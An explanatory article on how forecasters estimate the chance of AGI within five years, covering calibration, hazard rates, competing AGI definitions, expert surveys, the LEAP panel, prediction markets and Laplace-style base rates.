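# AGI within five years: how the odds are estimated and how reliable they are

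## What does a five-year probability of AGI claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or beats people at most or all cognitive work. Researchers, company leaders and forecasting groups publish widely differing odds that it will arrive within about five years. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates over the previous five years. Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years, while AI researchers in the latest large survey gave a similar milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2047.

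Part of that spread comes from real disagreement about technology. But people also give probabilities for different events, and they summarise similar beliefs in different ways. Comparing their estimates requires a few ideas from probability and a close look at what forecasters mean by AGI.

### A degree of belief

The 50% in "There is a 50% chance of AGI within five years" is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes that something will happen. It can't be measured by counting outcomes over thousands of trials, as the odds of rolling a six can, because nobody can rerun the next five years. Bets give the number a concrete meaning. Suppose a forecaster can choose between a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives within five years and a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. A forecaster who really believes the chance of AGI is 50% would have no preference,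 while one who believes it is 20% would choose the coin ticket.

No single outcome can show that a five-year probability of AGI was wrong. If AGI arrives in year four, someone who gave it a 20% chance can reply that things with a 20% chance do happen. But an outsider can check a long run of forecasts to see whether the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, when a calibrated weather service forecasts a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

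Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful, though. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, a common way of grading forecasts, also rewards telling likely wet days from likely dry ones. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on a wet day and 0.7² = 0.49 on a dry one. The person who always says 30% averages 0.21. Suppose a neighbour says 50% on half the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates. The neighbour is equally well calibrated but averages 0.17, because the forecasts identify which days are more likely to be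 wet.

A forecast of exactly 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so a forecaster who gives AGI an even chance of arriving within five years would get the same score if it arrived next year or never.

### Spreading the chance over the years

A five-year probability of AGI should come from a probability distribution over arrival years, which gives a share of belief to each year and a share to "later or never", adding up to 100%. A forecaster might put 5% on the first year, 10% on each of the next four, and 55% on "later or never". The five-year probability is the sum of the first five shares, 45%.

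The hazard rate is another way to express the same beliefs. It is the chance that AGI arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet. In the example just given, the first four years account for 35 percentage points of the probability and the fifth year for 10. If four years pass without AGI, 65 points remain, so the hazard in the fifth year is 10 out of 65, or about 15%.

The simplest assumption is a hazard that never changes. If the yearly hazard is h, the chance of getting through five years without AGI is (1 − h)⁵. Setting that equal to one half gives h = 1 − 0.5^(1/5), or about 0.13. A 50% chance within five years therefore amounts to a 13% chance each year, for as long as AGI has not arrived. (Dividing 50% by five gives 10%, which is too low, because the later years only count if the earlier ones pass without AGI.)

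Suppose someone makes this forecast in December 2026, and two years pass without AGI. The hazard is still 13%, so the chance of AGI within five years is still 50%, but those five years now end in December 2033. The chance of AGI by the original deadline, December 2031, has fallen from 50% to 1 − 0.87³, or about 34%. The forecaster can therefore keep saying "50% within five years" without contradicting themselves, even as the original deadline becomes harder to meet. But at a hazard of 13%, there was only a 25% chance of going ten years without AGI, and a one in eight chance of going fifteen. A forecaster who sees that happen should start to suspect that the hazard was lower than 13% all along.

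A constant hazard is a simplifying assumption that many forecasters would reject. Someone who thinks AI progress is speeding up might use yearly hazards of 5%, 8%, 12%, 17% and 22%, which also come to about 50% over five years. After two years without AGI, this person would still put the chance of AGI by the original deadline at about 43%, because most of the probability was in the later years. Someone who takes those two years as a sign that AGI is harder than expected would give a lower probability than their original yearly hazards imply. All of these reactions are compatible with the same five-year figure.

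### The median and the most likely year

Forecasters often summarize a whole distribution with one date, commonly the median or the mode. The median is the date by which the chance of AGI reaches 50%, and the mode is the single year with the largest share of the probability. With a constant 13% annual hazard, the median is five years away, but the most likely year is the next one, because arrival in any later year requires every year before it to pass without AGI. More generally, AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but could arrive very late, and this long tail tends to put the median later than the mode.

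The best-known confusion between a forecaster's most likely year and their median concerns *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). This detailed scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and passing human ability during 2027. Many readers took the title for a prediction that AGI would arrive that year. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, gives the April 2025 medians for AGI as 2028 for lead author Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland.

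In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland recalled that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. That median moved later during the writing. Scott Alexander, another co-author, said so on publication day in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, adding that they kept the date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one that moves faster than about four in five possible outcomes.

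These distributions are lopsided, which is easiest to see in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), released alongside the scenario. It estimates when an AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's median was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance on either side, ran from 2026 to some time after 2050, so it extended four years before the median and more than twenty years after it. Jurkovic's median was 2028, with an interval from 2026 to 2040. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033, with an interval from 2027 to beyond 2050.

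Confusing the mode with the median can make a forecast seem to change when it hasn't, or exaggerate a real change. When the AI Futures Project released a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that it had pushed back its date for AGI. The group objected that the newspapers were comparing its old most likely year with a different kind of figure from the new model. Kokotajlo's median did move from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of two to three years, but counting from the year in the title of "AI 2027" makes it nearly four.

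### Which AGI?

The main AGI forecasts are about quite different events, so a date or probability means little until one knows which event it refers to. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues report a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers about two milestones, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses its own test, given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The AI Futures Project forecasts a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), as currently defined by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, gave the journalist Alex Kantrowitz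 his own definition, which Kantrowitz published in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026).

| Target | Whom must the AI beat? | At what? | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Human workers | Every task | Works unaided and costs less; feasibility is enough |
| Full automation of labour | Human workers | Every occupation | Works unaided and costs less; feasibility is enough |
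| LEAP's AGI | The 90th-percentile professional, as of 2025 | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Commercially available; costs at most five times as much as human labour |
| SAR | A team of the world's best AI researchers, working without AI | AI research | A company would rather keep the AI than that team |
| TED-AI | Top human experts | Virtually all tasks, including all white-collar work | None on price or availability |
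| Hassabis's AGI | No one; it must match the greatest scientists, artists and athletes | All human cognitive abilities, and physical skill as well | None on price or availability |

SAR has the narrowest scope because it requires ability in only one profession. Hassabis requires the most originality. The system must be able to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, a theory on the level of general relativity, or a new genre of art, and proving an existing conjecture is not enough. The definitions of HLMI and full automation of labour mention genius less explicitly but set very high requirements for breadth and price. They exclude only work where being human matters in itself, such as jury service, so machines must also be able to do the work of electricians and surgeons.

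The targets differ in too many ways to rank from easy to hard. LEAP's test requires less ability than TED-AI, and a system can pass it while failing a tenth of the tasks and costing five times as much as a human. But the system has to be on sale, whereas a company could build TED-AI and keep it in-house. LEAP's AGI could therefore come later than TED-AI, even though it requires less ability.

LEAP's panel estimates when more than half of its own members will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gives an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that it does. Combining the two medians (80% × 50%) gives a rough estimate of a 40% chance by 2050, rather than the 50% that the date alone suggests.

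The same label can also refer to different thresholds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that used the initials HLMI too, for "human-level machine intelligence", but set a much lower threshold, requiring machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The definition of SAR has also loosened. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) originally defined it as an AI that equals the best human researcher while working thirty times as fast, in thirty times as many copies as the company has researchers.

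People can give very different forecasts for what looks like the same event when it is described in two ways. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 but of full automation of labour only by 2116, although machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people would seem able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ. One possible reason is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who got the other question had first thought about particular jobs, which may have brought the difficulties to mind. They may also have imagined machines actually replacing workers, although the question said to think of "feasibility, not adoption". This last explanation is plausible because Sarma and colleagues, in summarising the survey, describe full automation of labour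 as requiring economic deployment.

An AI capability can exist long before it is widely deployed. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, when widely available products use it, and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. US factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. AI may not have the same lag, because software spreads much faster. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

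Two people with identical expectations can therefore state different odds. Suppose Anna and Ben both see a 60% chance that AI will outdo the best AI researchers within five years. Both also think that if it does, it has an even chance of matching Einstein and Olympic gymnasts before the five years are up. Asked about "AGI", Anna says 60% because she has SAR in mind, while Ben says 30% because he has Hassabis's definition in mind. If reaching one target necessarily means having reached another, the first can't be more probable than the second.

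The definition of AGI matters more when the expected wait is shorter. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence argues that if someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast. It separates three stages in the automation of any field, according to what would happen if all the humans left. At "adequacy", machines alone could just barely keep the work going. At "parity", losing the humans would set the work back less than losing the machines. At "supremacy", output would rise without the humans, as in chess, where a human partner now holds the machine back. For AI research, the post guesses at a couple of years until adequacy, about two more until parity and up to one more until supremacy. All three stages would then fall within roughly five years, so a modest change in wording could move a forecast from early in that period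 to its end.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show a smaller gap between targets. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, but gave TED-AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their SAR forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, though they call for such a slowdown in the same post. People often leave out such conditions when they repeat a forecast. If a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance assuming no slowdown, and sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would delay AGI past the forecast window, the unconditional probability is 40%.

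One person's definition of AGI can also change between forecasts. Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that AGI was five to ten years away. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that later that year he expected it in two to three years and described it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. That sounds looser than "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", but he proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI at the same time, so his standard may not have changed.

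### Two questions in one number

Once the target and the conditions are fixed, a five-year estimate combines answers to two questions. Can known methods reach the target with more computing power, more data and steady refinement? If not, will somebody find the missing ideas and turn them into a working system within the five years?

In January, Hassabis told Kantrowitz that it remained to be seen whether scaling up existing ideas would be enough for AGI or whether "one or two more" big innovations were needed. If pushed, he would bet that they were needed, but he was sure that today's large models would be a key component either way. Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated the odds for a narrower version of the question. They gave a 30% chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher would be a scientific problem rather than an engineering one. They expected such a problem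 to delay progress rather than block it permanently, and guessed that human researchers working without AI help would need around five years to solve it, with an 80% interval of two to fifteen years.

Let s be the chance that known methods suffice for AGI, a the chance of AGI within five years if they do, and b the chance if they do not. The overall probability is then s × a + (1 − s) × b. Suppose Anna thinks it 60% likely that known methods suffice. She gives AGI a 70% chance within five years if they do and 20% if they do not, so her overall probability is 0.42 + 0.08, or 50%. Ben thinks it only 20% likely that known methods suffice. He agrees with Anna's 70% if they do, but he has more faith in new ideas and gives AGI a 45% chance if they do not. His overall probability is 0.14 + 0.36, also 50%. If strong evidence showed that known methods fall short, Anna's estimate would drop to about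 20%, while Ben's would drop only to about 45%.

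## How do surveys, panels and markets produce the odds?

Most published odds of AGI combine the judgements of many people, who each supply a few numbers and seldom explain them. There are several reasonable ways to turn those numbers into one probability or date, and they can give answers decades apart.

### Asking thousands of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, using almost the same questions each time. The dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour come from the 2023 survey. They are now out of date because the survey predates three years of rapid progress. The survey is still useful for understanding how such dates are produced, because Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the individual answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

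According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the organisers wrote to every author they could reach from six leading AI conferences and journals, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 (roughly 15%) took part. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI's dangers would have no special reason to answer. The organisers also paid participants, to bring in researchers who might not otherwise respond.

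Because 85% of the researchers didn't respond, the results could still be skewed. AI Impacts looked up details of many people who hadn't answered and found that those with a first degree from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. That group also tended to expect HLMI sooner, so the survey would probably have given a somewhat earlier date if everyone had answered. The other weakness, which a full response wouldn't fix, is that publishing papers about AI doesn't teach anyone to forecast it. Grace and colleagues make this point about their own respondents, and AI Impacts recommends treating the results as rough estimates.

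To fit in more questions, the organisers put each one to a random subset of participants. They asked 1,714 people about HLMI and 774 about full automation of labour. They also worded every question about timing in two ways and showed each person only one. With "fixed probabilities", participants said how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. With "fixed years", they gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

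Someone with a settled probability distribution over arrival years should give matching answers to both wordings, since the answers are points on the same curve. In Adamczewski's figures for the raw answers on HLMI, the two groups' answers didn't match.

| Question about HLMI | Median answer | Range of the middle 70% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 years | 2 to 20 years |
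| Years until a 50% chance | 20 years | 7 to 50 years |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 years | 15 to 100 years |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% to 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 4% to 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | 10% to 95% |

The median answer was a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years in the first group and within 40 years in the second, which got the fixed-years wording. The organisers assigned the wordings at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs. Grace and colleagues used fitted curves instead of raw answers and also found a twofold difference, with 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second. The fixed-years wording also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

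It did so for single occupations too. Among people who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median chance that machines could fully replace retail salespeople by 2043 was 50%. About 85% of those who named years instead said the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or earlier.

How a question is worded may affect the answers. People asked to name the year when the chance of HLMI reaches 90% may assume that it will arrive and that only the date is uncertain. Those asked for the chance within ten years can answer 0%, and at least 15% of them did.

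The wording matters a good deal for five-year odds. The median answer in the first group amounts to a 10% chance of HLMI within five years, while the median in the second group was 10% within ten years. The HLMI question didn't cover five years directly in both wordings, so we can't tell from the survey which group came closer to what researchers thought. They may not have had a settled view.

### From three answers to a curve

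To combine the two wordings, Grace and colleagues needed a full curve for each participant, showing the probability of HLMI by each future year. They used the gamma distribution, which gives curves that start at zero today, climb, then level off slowly. One number sets the curve's shape and another stretches it along the time axis. For each participant, a computer looks for the two numbers that bring the curve closest to the three answers.

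A participant who gave the median answer to all three fixed-probability questions would have said 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of about 17 years comes close to all three, giving roughly 10%, 50% and 88%. The curve also gives a probability for every other year, including 24% within ten years. The participant would not have given a ten-year figure, and the median among people who did give one was only 10%.

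A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. Adamczewski found that some of the fits were poor. One participant put the chance at 90% after 150 years, but the fitted curve reached 99.98%. When Adamczewski switched to more flexible curves that match every answer exactly, though, the combined result for the whole survey barely changed.

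### Averaging people who disagree

The method of combining the curves makes a much bigger difference. If three forecasters put the chance of AGI within five years at 5%, 20% and 80%, the mean is 35% and the median is 20%.

A third method is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the three forecasts become 1/19, 1/4 and 4. Their product is 1/19, and its cube root is about 0.375. Converting that back into a probability (0.375 ÷ 1.375) gives a combined forecast of 27%.

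The three methods differ in how much weight they give extreme opinions. If the most sceptical forecaster lowers their estimate from 5% to 0.5%, the mean falls from 35% to 33.5% and the median stays at 20%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 27% to 15%. That last drop makes sense if the forecaster has good reasons for thinking AGI ten times less likely, but much less sense if they wrote "0.5%" just to mean "no".

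For almost any year, many of the survey participants' curves are so close to 0% or 100% that they would pull the geometric mean to that extreme. Adamczewski had to cap the extreme forecasts to get a usable result, which then depended largely on the choice of cap. The ordinary mean behaved roughly like a geometric mean of odds with every forecast below 10% raised to 10% and every forecast above 90% lowered to 90%. Adamczewski considers that capping quite extreme, since half of the participants had to give the years in which their probability would reach exactly those two levels.

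Averaging the years instead of the probabilities works even worse. A few participants gave dates so distant that the mean wait for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years.

Grace and colleagues used the ordinary mean of the probabilities. For the early years, the mean is higher than the median because most people give low probabilities and a minority give high ones. For HLMI within ten years, for example, the mean of the direct answers was 18% and the median was 10%. For dates far in the future, the mean is lower than the median because a minority of sceptics lowers it.

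Adamczewski preferred the median and also pooled the answers about HLMI with those about full automation of labour, on the grounds that both describe machines outdoing people at all work. The table shows when each analysis reaches a 20%, 50% and 80% chance. (Adamczewski's rerun of the original method puts the 50% date for full automation at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
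|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

So the same survey can support either 2031 or 2048 as the date by which researchers saw a 20% chance. Adamczewski is tentative about the later date, with very low confidence that the median improves on the mean and moderate confidence in pooling the two questions. News reports and other summaries have mostly used the HLMI result, which is the earliest of the three for both 20% and 50%.

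Even the HLMI result gives fairly low odds for the next five years. The chance is 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2031. If HLMI has not arrived by the end of 2027, the chance that it arrives in the following four years is about 11% (10 of the remaining 90 percentage points), based on what researchers believed in October 2023.

The experts behind each combined curve disagree widely. In Adamczewski's pooled analysis, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. When asked about full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100, one large cluster of experts answered near 0% and another near 100%. The average falls between the two clusters, so it matches the views of very few experts.

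Grace and colleagues also used the survey to estimate timelines without asking for probabilities. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If an area has covered a third of the distance in ten years, it needs another twenty at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years. This is fairly consistent with the 24-year wait for HLMI, since one area should reach human level before machines can do everything, but it makes the 93-year wait for full automation look strange. The calculation assumes a steady pace, but 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, against 17% who said the first half.

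Because the questions stay nearly the same, the surveys can also show how opinion changes. The 50% date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the last two. The 2023 survey also drew on four more conferences and journals, but researchers from those venues held similar views to the others, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the shift to 2047. The date for full automation first moved later, from 2136 to 2164, and then earlier, to 2116.

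### A panel that predicts its own verdict

LEAP, the expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, questions its members every month. They include AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments. The eighth round of questions ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, so its AGI result is two and a half years newer than the one from the researchers' survey.

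The superforecasters and the experts both gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median date was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. The experts also gave a 25% chance that the date would fall by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Like the experts' median date, these figures apply only if the panel agrees before 2100. The overall chance by 2039 is therefore about 80% × 25%, or 20%. This is approximate because the person with the median chance of agreement may not also have the median answer about dates.

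The chance within five years must be much lower than 20%. If the yearly hazard (the chance of arrival in a given year, if it hasn't happened already) were constant over the thirteen years to 2039, a 20% total would imply a hazard of about 1.7% and a five-year chance of about 8%. But the experts' other dates suggest that the hazard rises with time, since going from 20% by 2039 to 40% by 2050 takes a hazard of about 2.6% a year. The five-year chance is therefore probably below 8%.

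The same experts think AI is more likely to have enormous effects by 2040 than the panel is to agree on AGI by 2039. LEAP asked them to place AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level ranking of technologies. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10. That adds up to a 35% chance of an impact at least comparable to agriculture's, compared with about a 20% chance of a panel majority on AGI by 2039. Part of the gap may arise because the first figure is based on means and the second on medians. But the two answers can also be consistent, because AI might transform the world and yet fail LEAP's test in a few occupations.

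It isn't entirely clear how demanding the panellists took that test to be. The main text of the article that reports the results uses the 90th-percentile professional as the standard, but a footnote refers to beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard.

LEAP uses its own members as judges of whether AGI has arrived. It is hard to write a test for AGI that will still seem sensible in twenty years, and a panel can weigh evidence that nobody foresaw when the question was written. But this means that the panellists are forecasting a vote. Someone who is sure that AI will meet the definition in 2032, but expects the other panellists to argue about it for five years, should answer 2037. Someone who expects excitement to lead the panel to declare AGI too soon should give a date earlier than when they think AI will meet the definition.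 The published dates therefore mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel, and readers can't separate the two.

An earlier LEAP question, about the state of AI in 2030, shows how easily readers can mistake a forecast of the panel's opinion for the probability of an outcome. It described several scenarios, including a "rapid" one in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outdoes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Panellists estimated what share of the panel would say each scenario was closest to reality. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which LEAP's organisers at first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

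Two panellists could both have answered 23% while expecting very different things. One might be certain that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case that 23% of the panel will call rapid, and so see almost no chance that most of the panel will. The other might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. After critics objected, the organisers changed the report to say that the average expert thought 23% of panellists would pick the rapid scenario. The new wording also makes clear that reality only has to resemble that scenario more than the others, so some of the feats it describes might never happen.

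The AGI question avoids the first of these problems because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so its answers can be treated as probabilities of agreement, though not of AGI itself. They may also be too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred over the previous 18 months, and that superforecasters had expected even slower progress than the experts.

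Some small forecasting teams, such as the AI Futures Project, expect powerful AI much sooner than LEAP's panel does. Members of a small team can debate a question before settling on a number, which thousands of survey participants cannot do. But they may also talk each other into the same mistake, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

### Betting on AGI

Prediction markets let people bet money on their forecasts. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens by a set date and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 30 cents, people commonly read that as a 30% chance. Traders who think the real chance is higher can buy, and those who think it is lower can bet against it, so the price should reflect what all of them know.

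The contract needs a rule for deciding whether AGI has arrived, and announcements by prominent people would make a poor one. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test. A contract that relied on company statements might have paid out then, but one that used LEAP's definition would have required much more evidence.

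Question writers can list specific tests instead. Metaculus, a forecasting site where people compete for accuracy without staking money, has a long-running AGI question that requires a single system to pass as human during two hours of questioning by people trying to expose it, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and reach set scores on tests of expert knowledge and programming. Such a list makes the outcome easier to settle, but it can differ from what most people mean by AGI. For example, a system might transform office work but fail because no robot can assemble the car, or pass every test and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs.

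Contracts based on exact scores can be disputed too. In ARC-AGI-3, an AI must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this test with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next. The outcome of a contract that required 90% would depend on which software its rules allowed.

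Even with perfect rules, prices for distant events can be far from what traders believe, because a bet ties up money. Suppose everyone believes AGI has a 5% chance of arriving within five years, but the contract trades at 15 cents. Betting against AGI costs 85 cents and pays $1 with 95% probability, for an expected gain of about 12% over the five years. A savings account at 4% a year would earn about 22% in the same time with no risk, so nobody has a good reason to correct the price.

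Suppose everyone believes AGI has a 5% chance. At that interest rate, betting against it is worthwhile only if the contract costs more than about 22 cents, and buying it is worthwhile only below about 4 cents. Any price in between is consistent with that belief. If everyone believes the chance is 50%, the range is about 41 to 59 cents. These ranges are narrower if the exchange pays interest on the money held in bets or if the deadline is nearer, so a market's odds for the next few months are more reliable than its odds for 2031.

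Unlike the result of an election or a sports match, AGI could also change what money is worth to the person who wins the bet. Some people expect AGI to make everyone so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters, and others expect a disaster that would leave them unable to spend their winnings. Suppose a trader believes that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the deadline, and that a dollar will be worth half as much to them if it does. Leaving interest aside, they should pay no more than 33 cents for a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives. At that price, an even chance of gaining 67 cents at half value balances an even chance of losing 33 cents at full value. The price in a market full of such traders would imply a 33% chance of AGI, even though every one of them believed the chance was 50%.

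## What odds follow from seventy years without AGI?

One way to estimate the odds of AGI uses little more than the fact that researchers have tried to build it for seventy years without success. It needs no survey or market and is simple enough to redo on paper. The seventy years start in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. Each year since then counts as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and each failure is evidence that the chance is small.

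### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the basic formula to work out how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. The same mathematics applies to AGI, except that every trial has failed.

Laplace assumed that, before any trials, the yearly chance of success, p, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Suppose a computer picks p at random from that range, then picks another number the same way each year, and AGI arrives in the first year whose number is below p. AGI doesn't arrive in the first n years exactly when p is the smallest of the n + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability of n failures in a row is 1/(n + 1).

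By the same reasoning, the probability of n + 1 failures is 1/(n + 2). After n failures, the chance that the next year also fails is therefore (n + 1)/(n + 2), which leaves a 1/(n + 2) chance of success, a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. At the end of 2026, after 70 failures, the rule gives AGI a 1 in 72 chance of arriving in 2027. The chance of five more failures is the probability of 75 failures (1/76) divided by the probability of 70 (1/71), which is 71/76. That leaves a 5/76 chance, or about 6.6%, of AGI by the end of 2031.

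The rule gives absurd results for the early years. As Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out, it implies that the researchers at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%. The choice of unit hardly matters now (after seventy years without AGI, the five-year probability is 6.7% counting in months and 6.6% counting in years), but the early optimism still inflates the result. Under Laplace's rule, the failures so far are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. Anyone who had good reason in 1956 to expect a long wait should therefore put the five-year probability below 6.6%.

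The rule's estimate also doesn't depend on what people are trying to do. If they had spent the same seventy years trying to build a ladder to the moon, the rule would put their chance of finishing by 2031 at 6.6%.

### Adding a guess about difficulty

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, generalised Laplace's rule by adding a first-trial probability, f. This is the probability someone should have assigned to AGI arriving in the first year of research. After n years without AGI, the chance that it arrives in the next year is 1/(1/f + n). Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule.

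To extend this to m years, multiply the chances that each year fails. The next year fails with probability (1/f + n − 1)/(1/f + n), the year after with probability (1/f + n)/(1/f + n + 1), and so on. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving (1/f + n − 1)/(1/f + n + m − 1). Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of AGI in the next m years:

m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

With n = 70 and m = 5, setting f = 1/2 again gives 5/76. Davidson's preferred value of 1/300 gives 5/374, or about 1.3%. Setting n = 0 gives the probability that each value of f would have implied in 1956.

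| First-trial probability | Wait for a 50% chance, as seen in 1956 | Chance of AGI in 2027–2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 year | 6.6% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 4.0% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 2.9% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 1.3% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 0.5% |

However high f is, the five-year chance stays below 5/75, or 6.7%. A forecaster who gives odds of 20% or 50% must therefore be relying on evidence other than the number of calendar years since 1956.

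The table also shows that seventy years of failure is weaker evidence against AGI than it sounds. If f is 1/300, the failures lower the yearly chance only to 1/370. Someone who cites those seventy years as grounds for a 0.5% chance of AGI by 2031 must have been very doubtful to begin with or have some other reason.

The formula assumes a particular degree of confidence in f. Davidson's full version adds a setting, the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If f is 1/100, fifty failures lower the yearly chance to 1/150 with one virtual success, but to 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson thought the second drop was far too large, since fifty failures in a row are not very surprising when each year has a 1% chance. He mostly used one virtual success. Using half of one would lower the 1.3% to about 1.1%.

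### What is AGI like?

Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. To choose f, he looked at how often people had achieved comparable things. A set of similar past cases is called a reference class, and how often they succeeded is the base rate. AGI fits several reference classes, which suggest different values of f.

Davidson gave most weight to the reference class of ambitious but feasible technologies that an established research field was trying to build. His eleven examples took a median of 75 years. One was the atom bomb, which physicists built in 1945 even though their field had not known about the strong nuclear force in 1930. Partly because the list leaves out fields that failed, his cautious estimate from this class was a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years (f = 1/300). His optimistic estimate was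 50% in the first fifty years (f of about 1/50).

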